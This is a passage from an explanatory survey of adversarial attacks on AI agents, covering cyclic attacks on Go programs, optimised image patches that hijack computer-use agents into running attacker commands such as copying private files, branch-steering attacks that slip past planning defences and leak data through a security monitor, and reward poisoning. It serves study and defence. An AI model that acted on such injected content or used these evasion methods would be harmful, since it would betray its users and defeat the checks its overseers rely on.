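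Pelrine won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt with the same strategy. FineArt is closed, so keeping a model's weights and outputs private does not necessarily protect it. An attacker can find a weakness in an open program and try it on a closed one.

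### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began retraining it against the attack in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then beat the versions of December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training.

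**Repeated adversarial training.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against a frozen adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its ordinary strength. KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. The final version still lost often to the last adversary and to others that were not used in the nine rounds.

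KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from nearby points on the board. The team suspected that this local processing caused the error with rings. They trained a new Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but it also lost to a cyclic attack.

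The table gives the adversary's win rate for different amounts of search by the victim. Cost is the adversary's total training as a share of the victim's, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from. All figures come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Victim | Type of attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
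| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Same | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Cyclic, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
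| Same | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% includes the 2,223 GPU-days already used to train the original adversary, which was the starting point for the transformer's adversary. The transformer program itself had only 563 GPU-days of training. Beating it took about 409 additional GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's own training. That is still a lot of compute compared with the other attacks, so this result is better evidence of what causes the weakness than of how little compute an attacker needs to exploit it.

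The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's plain-language account, explains that KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones, then tries to capture one back. The rules forbid this recapture because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had looked lost. The attack is less effective when KataGo searches more. The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained with the rule against repetition, and its network even receives a marker for moves that the rule forbids.

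### Why new attacks kept appearing

Rings vary in size, in how many liberties the group inside has, in whether the two groups share any liberties, and in whether other nearby groups are also in danger. David Wu, KataGo's creator, described this as a combinatorial explosion in Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Developers can add many examples, he said, and still miss a configuration that the network gets wrong.

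Rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups can also fail for rings. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent controls. In a ring, two eyes that fail this check can still keep the group alive. Wu said that people usually grasp such an exception quickly once someone explains it, but a neural network seems to need many examples of each variation.

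Tseng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their nine rounds of training. KataGo learned to handle one version of the attack and then lost to the next. Successive adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These changes are minor to a human, and the same defence works against all of them.

Most attacks used rings partly because most of the adversaries started training as copies of an earlier cyclic adversary, so a new kind of ring was the easiest attack for them to find. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds is better evidence of a weakness to rings, because it started from an early version that did not yet use rings and still developed a cyclic attack. The gift adversary started from the same early version and found a different attack. Rings therefore seem to be an unusually large weakness in these programs, but not the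 only one.

The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does. However, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the weakness in a convolutional network trained on a million human games without self-play. In tests based on 24 games from the original attack, the adversary succeeded against this network 70.44% of the time. Competent human players rarely let such rings form, so the most likely common cause is that rings are rare in both kinds of training data.

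Ju and colleagues also used the same human games to train a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and the adversary's success rate fell to 23.91%. This suggests that network design matters somewhat, but the test used an existing adversary rather than one trained against the mixed network. A retrained adversary might win more often. The official KataGo won every game against the original adversary, then lost almost half its games to a retrained version.

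### The case for retraining

These results arguably understate what retraining achieved. It reliably stopped the attacks it targeted, took little compute, and made new attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and training it further did not help. At 4,096 visits, adversaries won 97% of games against the official KataGo before retraining and 75% against the May 2024 version. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

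The compute figures for attacks on the official program are less encouraging. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days to train, 65% more than the 2,223 for the original adversary. KataGo's own training compute had almost doubled in the meantime, so the attacker's compute relative to KataGo's hardly changed. Attackers can also build on their earlier work, just as defenders can. Of the 3,671 GPU-days, 3,378 had already gone into the adversary that beat the May 2023 version, so an attacker who had kept that adversary needed only about 293 more, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 KataGo.

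Defenders also have to find the attacks before they can train against them. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The final defended program was also weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might make the approach work. Defenders could also train against a population of different opponents, or let the victim keep learning while attackers probe it. Neither team tested these methods against cyclic attacks.

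### Where the weakness stands in 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that the problem is "still unsolved" as a matter of research. He also said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Both can be true, because an adversary needs only one kind of position that the program still gets wrong.

The last official KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues reported attacking successfully is from May 2024. According to the training site run by KataGo's developers, the first official release to support transformer networks came out on 29 July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. By November, a transformer was the run's strongest reliably rated network. No one appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. The 2024 experiment suggests that a transformer alone will not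 remove the weakness, but the program it tested was much weaker and had no special training on rings.

More recently, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb" with messy moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, August 2026). This resembles Pelrine's earlier wins, but Ke's remark is an anecdote and does not show which versions are still vulnerable.

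A human win over KataGo need not involve this weakness. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently won by playing well.

In every one of these games, a text filter would have received only a list of legal moves.

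## Images on the screen of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. If a user asks it to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, for example, the agent takes a screenshot, opens the browser, takes another screenshot, types the site's address, and continues until it has an answer. The model receives every picture in those screenshots, including pictures that strangers posted. An attacker can therefore change what the agent observes by posting an image, without access to the user's computer.

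### From screenshot to click

The agent that Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked in *MIP against Agent* has a common design. Software called a screen parser finds the buttons, icons and text in a screenshot, draws a numbered box around each one and lists their descriptions. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then receives the marked screenshot, the parser's list, the user's request, the developer's instructions and notes on earlier steps. It replies in text, usually with reasoning followed by a command, such as a click on box 21. Ordinary software extracts and executes the command, and the agent takes a new screenshot of the result.

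Other computer-use agents have no parser. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive only the screenshot, with no page text or list of buttons, and reply with the screen coordinates of their next click.

A filter can check the text tokens in the model's input before the model processes them. The screenshot is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, each from 0 to 255. A vision network inside the model converts this grid into internal values without first describing the picture in text. The parser does describe the screen in text, but it covers only the elements it detects. If an attacker shifts the colours in a photograph by a few levels, the parser's list can stay the same while the model's reply changes.

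### Malicious image patches

Aichberger and colleagues call their attack a malicious image patch. The attacker first chooses a text y that the agent's software would execute as a series of actions. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of an image until a model that sees it on the screen writes y, whatever the user asked for. In simplified form, the problem is:

minimise L(f(p, q(s + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and δ = 0 outside the patch

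Here, s is the marked screenshot, δ is the attacker's change, q resizes the image for the model, p is all the text in the model's input, and f is the model. L is small when the model is likely to output y. The limit ε works as it does in the pixel-noise attacks on Atari agents.

Attacking a computer-use agent through an image on its screen is harder than attacking a game-playing agent, where the noise only has to change one choice among a few actions. The noise has to make a computer-use agent write dozens of tokens in the exact format that its software accepts, and the attacker controls only part of what the agent sees.

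The team used the model's gradients to adjust the pixels in small steps until every token of y had a probability above 99%. It also required the patch to leave the parser's output unchanged, so it chose a part of the screen with no boxes and checked regularly that the parser still drew none there. The check never failed, so a filter that inspects the parser's list would have found nothing new.

The tests took place in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment for agents that operate Windows. The agent ran on an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision series. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen and was either part of the desktop background or the image in a post on the social network Bluesky. The team chose two harmful outputs, 33 and 52 tokens long, and counted an attack as successful only when the agent's reply matched the chosen output exactly.

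The results depend on the model's temperature setting. At temperature 0 the model always writes the most likely next token, and at 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. If each of 33 tokens has a probability of at least 0.99, the model writes all of them correctly at least 0.99³³ ≈ 72% of the time at temperature 1, and every time at temperature 0.

The team first optimised each patch for one request and one screenshot. These patches always worked on that pair and often with other requests, but never on a different screen. The team then optimised each patch on 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with at most 3,000 for the earlier patches. The ranges below cover both harmful outputs and, except in the mid-task row, both settings.

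| Patch and test | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-screen patch, new requests | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One-screen patch, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Many-screen patch, requests and screens used to make it | 100% | 90–93% |
| Many-screen patch, new requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Same, with a different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Same, but in the middle of a task (social media only) | 42–67% | 38–45% |

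The new screens were fairly similar to the old ones. Desktop icons moved but never covered the patch, and the other posts on the social media page changed, but the attacker's post always came first. A different parser is a bigger change because it draws different boxes and writes a different list to describe them.

For the mid-task test, the agent started at an empty desktop and had to navigate to the site on its own, which took one to ten steps. The team then placed the patch in the screenshot. At temperature 1, the agent failed to reach the site in four runs out of five, so agents seem to need a low temperature to work reliably. Patches also generally succeed more often at low temperatures.

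### Which models a patch can reach

A patch can work on several models if the attacker optimises it on all of them. One patch, optimised on three Llama 3.2 models that differ in size and training, succeeded at least 92% of the time on each, even at temperature 1. It failed on a fourth model from the same series that it had not been optimised on, where it made the harmful output only slightly more likely.

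This restricts the attack mainly to agents whose model the attacker can download. An attacker could try to optimise a patch on open models and use it on closed ones, but Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested two such transfer attacks in *Repeat-After-Me*, and neither succeeded once on commercial or open models. They suggest that transfer fails because a model has so many possible outputs. A classifier with K labels has K possible answers, while a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible replies of length L.

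Researchers report some transfer to closed models, but for goals much easier than producing an exact command. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the victim model's caption for the altered image resembles its caption for a second image chosen in advance.

Aichberger and colleagues reply that if agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack that works one time in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could spread the patch to other agents by reposting it, but they did not test this.

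### From words to effects

Aichberger and colleagues measured whether the agent wrote the harmful text. Liu, Sun and colleagues (*AgentHijack*, 2026) also followed what happened afterwards. They placed patches of 700 by 500 pixels on two websites they controlled, a GitHub project page and a copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers. They changed each pixel by at most about 32 levels out of 255. They attacked five open models, using each model's gradients to make a separate patch for it.

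Each model faced 15 harmful aims, such as copying a private file or stopping a service, on two websites and during four harmless tasks. That makes 120 cases per model and 600 in all. The paper reports three success rates:

- Target text produced: the model's output contains the full command the attacker chose.
- Output accepted as an action: the agent's software recognises the output as the intended action.
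- Intended effect achieved: a check of the computer confirms that, for example, the file has moved or the service has stopped.

| Model | Target text produced | Accepted as an action | Intended effect achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
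| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The fall from 84.5% to 47.0% probably has two causes. Liu and colleagues describe the first rate as an offline measure on stored screenshots, and the other two as live measures. In a live test, the browser has to display the patch, and cropping, compression or a small shift in layout can spoil it. Agents also wrote commands that their software would not accept. Aguvis-7B often produced explanations or broken fragments, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B tended to click in the wrong place or repeat an action.

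An accepted action could still fail if the agent typed into the wrong window, did things in the wrong order or lacked the necessary permission. Most of EvoCUA-8B's accepted actions failed at this stage, whereas 67 of Qwen3.5-4B's 80 had the intended effect. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for more than half of the 122 full successes. The other four models together had a full success rate of 11.5%.

Some conditions favoured the attacker. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal (a window for typed commands), which the attack also needed. The team also placed the patch at the exact position they had trained it for. In a separate test, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at that position and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions. The attack might therefore fail on a real web page whose layout changes with screen size.

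When the attack worked, it could be hard to notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, carried out the attacker's command and then went back to installing the software the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the software was installed would have seen nothing wrong.

### An attack that keeps its success rate

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, count an attack as successful only if the browser carries out the attacker's chosen action. By that standard, the best earlier image attack they tested succeeded 17.4% of the time, while their own attack, WebMirage, succeeded 91.9% across 2,250 tasks and six vision-language models.

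In WebMirage, the attacker controls a single image, such as a product photograph in an online shop, and tries to make the agent choose that product. Earlier attacks trained an image to make the agent give one fixed reply, such as a click on element 21. But a shop may list its products in a different order on the next visit, and element 21 may then be another seller's product. Han and colleagues rebuilt the page many times during optimisation, with the image in different positions and beside different products, and trained the image to make the agent reply with whichever number the image had on that page. They also analysed the agent's code to find which words in the reply determine the click, and concentrated the optimisation on those words.

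The two papers do not contradict each other, because WebMirage sets an easier goal. A shopping agent will click on some product anyway, so the attacker only has to change which one. In AgentHijack, the agent has to write and run a command unrelated to its task. The easier goal may also explain why WebMirage worked on some models that Han and colleagues had not used to make the image, while the patch of Aichberger and colleagues failed on a new model. Still, much of the earlier attacks' failure came from how their designers optimised them, so a low success rate in an older test is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

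### Is this visual prompt injection?

Whether existing work on prompt injection covers these image attacks depends partly on how the term is defined, and researchers use it in different ways. *VPI-Bench* (2025) uses "visual prompt injection" to mean malicious visual instructions in a web page, such as text in a pop-up window. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of prompt-injection detectors, also includes attacks that rely on pixel changes too small to see. Liu and colleagues distinguish their patches from general prompt injection because the patches contain no explicit natural language.

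An optimised image patch has much in common with indirect prompt injection. It arrives in third-party content and makes the agent abandon or add to the user's task. A definition of prompt injection that covers any content a model follows like an instruction could include it. But the patch contains no readable instruction, and the attacker did not write one. The attacker optimised the patch directly to raise the probability of certain output tokens.

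The difference matters most for detection. Software can extract readable text from an image and pass it to a filter, but an optimised patch contains no text to extract. In WAInjectBench, detectors that examine images caught only 12–29% of the attacks with imperceptible changes. For pop-ups with visible text, one image detector caught 75%, while detectors that read text missed almost all of them. Text filters can therefore miss even readable attacks unless software first extracts the words from the image.

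Some defences that don't look for suspicious text also have trouble with computer-use agents. MELON, which compares an agent's tool calls with those of a hidden second run, suits agents whose calls have clear meanings. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) point out that clicks and keystrokes reveal little about an agent's goal, and that a live desktop usually can't be reproduced exactly for the second run. Checking the screenshot can also fail, because it doesn't show the address behind a button. Zhang and colleagues built pop-ups that look like ordinary sign-in or security notices but have a button that leads to the attacker's site.

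Some training in 2026 includes images. In the GPT-Red project, Wallace and colleagues gave the attacking model an image generator and let it place pictures in web pages, documents and screenshots of a computer. The attacks they describe are pictures containing written instructions, such as a banner advertisement or an altered receipt. A model that learns to ignore written instructions in pictures may still be vulnerable to pixels optimised against it, and the paper does not report testing this.

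The objection has some force for commercial models, however. Chen and colleagues put readable text into images and made GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro issue harmful tool calls at least 47% of the time. The optimised images they tried did not work. Readable instructions are therefore probably the greater threat to agents on closed models at present, but anyone running an agent on an open model has to consider both kinds of attack.

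### Planning before looking

Aichberger and colleagues suggest blurring, cropping or recompressing each screenshot to disrupt a patch, but this could also stop the agent from reading small buttons. Privilege separation, as in CaMeL, limits what a deceived model can do by keeping untrusted content away from the planning model.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that screens are predictable enough for a planner to prepare for the likely possibilities without seeing any of them. This would let a computer-use agent plan its actions in advance, as a model that sends emails through a tool can, even though clicking on a screen seems to require seeing it first.

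Suppose the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The planner receives only the request and writes a program. The program might open a browser if none is open, check whether a weather site is on the screen, close any cookie notice, find the search box and type the city's name. A separate vision model looks at the screen while the program runs. It can describe what is there, supply the coordinates of a button or help answer a yes-or-no question. The program uses this information to choose its next step, but neither the vision model nor anything on the screen can add a step.

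A malicious patch that makes the vision model write a harmful command would achieve little, because the program expects a description, a position, or a yes-or-no answer from the model and treats any output as data. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that every action the agent takes belongs to a plan the attacker could not alter.

These plans contain an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for a set of office tasks in which agents use tools with clear functions. Roughly half of each plan covers situations that do not occur in a given run.

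### What the separation costs

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of large commercial models and improves the performance of small open models by up to 19%. Both figures come from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and in both cases the new design had more than one attempt.

The 57% refers to 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved by itself in a single attempt of at most 15 steps. With Claude as the vision model behind a separate planner, the agent solved 62 of them in up to five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first. The comparison leaves out any tasks that only the agent with the separate planner could solve, so it may slightly understate that agent's performance. But on a real computer, a failed attempt can leave unwanted changes, and the user may not know which of five attempts to trust.

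The 19% improvement depends on the separated version's extra attempts. UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone scored 24.4% with one attempt, while the separated version scored 29.0% with up to three. Both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as solved. With one attempt each, UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone solved 60 of the other 339 tasks and the separated version solved 51.

Most of the performance comes from the planner. On one set of 60 tasks, three very different vision models had success rates within 3.3 percentage points of each other after five attempts. Detailed guidance on how to check the screen before acting raised UI-TARS's success rate on these tasks from 18.3% to 58.3% in three attempts. The whole system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which seems a modest increase for ruling out a class of attack.

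The guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each had this protection. One agent retrieved text from a database, including an instruction that an attacker had planted there. A second agent inserted the text into a request to a third, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added an email to its plan.

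### Branch steering

Even with control-flow integrity, an attacker can influence which part of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, the program for the weather forecast closes a cookie notice if the vision model finds one. An attacker can buy an advertisement on the page that looks like a cookie notice. The vision model mistakes the advertisement for a notice, the program clicks on it as the plan specifies, and the click opens the attacker's website.

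The false content can be invisible to a person. In another of their tests, the user wanted a database of natural products on a medical website. Optimised pixels in a banner made the vision model pick a particular drug's link instead and describe the drug as a natural product. The link was real and the explanation sounded reasonable, so a second model that checked the answer did not reject it.

Foerster and colleagues tried two kinds of cross-check. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code. It detected a fake cookie notice in a standard image advertisement, because the code labelled it as an advertisement, but missed one in a format where the advertiser supplies the code. The second used an independent model to review the screenshot and the answer. This second check had difficulty telling fake cookie notices from real ones without also blocking harmless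 actions, and it missed the optimised banner.

Branch steering can also leak information, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows with a small formal example. A plan queries the quarantined model about the user's private notes, then sends an outsider 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A security monitor blocks any message that contains private data, but it lets 1 and 0 through because they are constants from the plan. If an injected instruction makes the answer depend on a private fact, the outsider learns that fact from the number.

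Zingrillo and colleagues tested 74 attacks designed for branch steering, which succeeded 87.8% of the time against the design of Foerster and colleagues and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent. Separation alone therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who steers the agent into branches that the plan already contains. However, these attacks are a deliberately hard test, and the separated agent still excludes actions outside its plan.

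The team's own system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees the screen. A branch for posting a comment might allow only one type of request to one website. COBRA enforces these limits on the web requests and tool calls that leave the computer, because the same click might open a preview or confirm a payment. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the team's benchmark, including variations that the other agents could not run, and kept 97% of normal performance.

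The limits work best when COBRA has a list of what each website can do. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On another benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without such lists, and none did with them. Few sites publish these lists. The team's tool for generating them covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 browser tasks.

Given up to five attempts per task, COBRA with Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles completed 38.8% of 361 tasks, while an ordinary agent built on the same model completed 51.0%. COBRA's planner still has to predict what the screen will look like.

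COBRA cannot verify that the vision model's output is true. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy an item only if it costs less than $50, and the shop's checkout request contains the item's number but not its price. The agent has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review could display a false one. If the agent relies on the false price, it can buy the right item from the right shop, through a branch the user approved, for $50 or more.

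## Reward poisoning: changing the numbers an agent learns from

The attacks so far target agents whose training is over. In reward poisoning, the attacker changes only the reward, while the agent is still learning. The agent sees the true state, its action has the normal effect, and the environment produces the true reward r. The attacker then replaces r with r + Δ before it reaches the agent. The agent therefore learns whichever policy earns the most under the altered rewards. If the attacker chooses Δ well, this is the attacker's target policy, π†.

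Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study this in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values Q(s, a) and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + Δ + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how far one new experience moves the estimate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The attacker only adds the term Δ to the reward, and the agent's ordinary update then carries that change into the estimate.

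### How much the attacker has to change

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.4. An attacker wants it to choose the second and can shift each reward by at most c. The most effective attack lowers the first reward by c and raises the second by c, so the second action has the higher average reward only if 0.4 + c > 1.0 − c, or c > 0.3. With c = 0.25, the agent receives average rewards of 0.75 and 0.65 and still prefers the first action. With c = 0.5, it receives 0.5 and 0.9 and learns to choose the second.

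In a task with many steps, smaller changes may be enough because they add up. Shifting every reward by c changes the value of a state by up to c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), which is 10c if γ is 0.9. Suppose the attacker wants to change the agent's choice in one state, where the long-run values of the best action and the target action differ by 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the theorems of Zhang and colleagues imply that every attack on Q-learning eventually fails if c is below 0.03, and that some attack succeeds if c is above 0.57. They don't settle what happens between those values. With γ = 0, both thresholds are 0.3, as in the two-action example.

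The attacker may also want to keep the total change small. Shifting every reward by 0.5 changes the rewards by a total of 5,000 over 10,000 steps. The attacker could instead lower only the first action's reward, by 0.7, from 1.0 to 0.3. Each change is larger, but the attacker makes it only when the agent picks the first action, which the agent soon learns to avoid. If the agent picks that action 200 times in 10,000 steps, the total change is 140.

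### Why some tasks resist cheap poisoning

An attacker can't always succeed by changing so little. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for tasks called linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describe each combination of state s and action a. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ, where θ holds the weights, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which each combination has its own feature.

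The agent trains for T episodes using a no-regret algorithm, which is one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero as training continues. The paper defines a task as attackable if, whichever no-regret algorithm the agent uses, the attacker can make it follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes while the total size of the attacker's changes grows more slowly than T.

The test looks for false weights θ† that make the target policy the best one by the widest possible margin ε. Leaving out the separate weights for each step of an episode, it is:

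maximise ε, subject to

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε, for every other action a
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ
- ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards. The first two conditions apply in every state that the target policy visits. The first requires the target action's value to exceed that of any alternative by at least ε. The second keeps the target action's true reward, so the attacker only needs to change rewards when the agent takes a different action. The third limits the size of the false weights. The task is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin, ε*, is above zero.

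In the two-action example, the features affect whether the task is attackable. If each action has its own feature, the attacker can set the first action's reward to 0 and leave the second at 0.4. That gives a margin of 0.4, so the task is attackable.

Now suppose speed is the only feature, with a true weight of 1. It is 1.0 for the fast action and 0.4 for the slow one, so the rewards are the same as before. But keeping the slow action's reward at its true value requires 0.4 × θ† = 0.4, so θ† must be 1. The fast action's reward then stays at 1.0, and ε* = 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6.

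The attacker can still report a reward of 0 whenever the agent picks the fast action. But the agent estimates one weight from all its experience, and each truthful reward for the slow action moves that estimate back towards 1. The agent then returns to the fast action, and the attacker has to change the reward again. To make the slow action look better permanently, the attacker needs a negative weight, which means changing the slow action's reward by more than 0.4 every time. The total change to the rewards then grows in proportion to the length of training.

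"Robust" therefore means that an attack is possible but requires extensive changes to the rewards. Robustness also depends on how the agent represents the task. An agent that stored a separate value for each action would have no such protection, even with the same two rewards. The proof needs only one algorithm that resists attacks using small changes, and the paper uses LSVI-UCB, a standard method for linear MDPs with no special defences. The result applies to one target policy at a time. An attacker who cannot impose one policy with small changes might settle for a similar one, and the paper extends the test to some sets of similar policies.

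### Testing the prediction

Few realistic tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that learns features under which a task is approximately linear. CTRL's output varies from run to run, so the test classed some representations of the same task as vulnerable and others as robust. The team collected 100 of each kind and attacked agents training on them for up to 20,000 episodes.

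The attacker tried to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, run backwards. In MountainCar, the attacker wanted the car to climb the wrong hill, and in Pendulum, the attacker wanted the agent to hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the attacker tried to keep the agent from its goal. The table shows how often the results matched the prediction. The cost counted as having "tapered off" if it fell below a straight line fitted to the early part of training.

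| Task | Vulnerable: cost tapered off | Vulnerable: agent learned target behaviour | Robust: cost did not taper off | Robust: agent did not learn target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but the attacker still produced the target behaviour in 7–12% of the cases the test had classed as robust. The results also don't show that any of the four tasks is inherently robust, because vulnerable and robust representations came from the same tasks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not guarantee anything about the original environment.

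In artificial tasks with ε* well away from zero, the test's verdict stayed at least 98% accurate despite noise in the reward weights. With ε* close to zero, accuracy fell from 98% to 60% at the highest noise level. Errors in the features are a bigger problem, because even small ones often reversed the verdict, and in a realistic task the features are estimates. A developer could use the test to find representations that are easy to poison, but a verdict of "robust" would be weak evidence that a representation is hard to poison.

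### What the attacker has to know

The test assumes an attacker who knows the whole task. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption, but their attacker can also read the agent's current table of values, which makes the attack much faster. An attacker who fixes the false rewards in advance may have to wait until the agent visits every state by chance, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. With access to the table, the attacker can use false rewards to lead the agent to each state where its choice has to change, starting with the most distant. The number of steps then grows only polynomially, provided there are few such states and the attacker can make large enough changes to the rewards.

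In U2, an attack from *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker starts with no knowledge of the task or the learning algorithm. The attack applies when many agents learn the same task one after another, as virtual assistants might. While the first agents train, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions but replaces every reward the agents receive with a 1 or 0 chosen by coin flip. No action is then better than any other, and an agent has to try them all to find this out. Once the records are good enough, the attacker calculates penalties that would make the target policy π† the best one in every version of the task that fits the records, and applies them to the remaining agents.

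Rakhsha and colleagues prove that U2's average cost can come close to that of the best known attack with full knowledge. With enough agents, the cost of the exploration phase becomes negligible. The proof assumes that tasks have a finite number of states and actions and that agents learn efficiently. In practice, the owner would probably notice that the first agents learned nothing useful from coin flips.

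The attack in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025) needs no exploration phase. It uses one rule:

Δ = −B · d(a, π†(s))

B is the largest penalty the attacker may impose, and d is the distance between the agent's action and the target action, scaled from 0 to 1. When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, it loses B for any action except the target and receives the true reward for the target. The attacker needs a copy of the target policy and must see the agent's state and action, but doesn't need to know the reward function, the transition probabilities or the learning algorithm.

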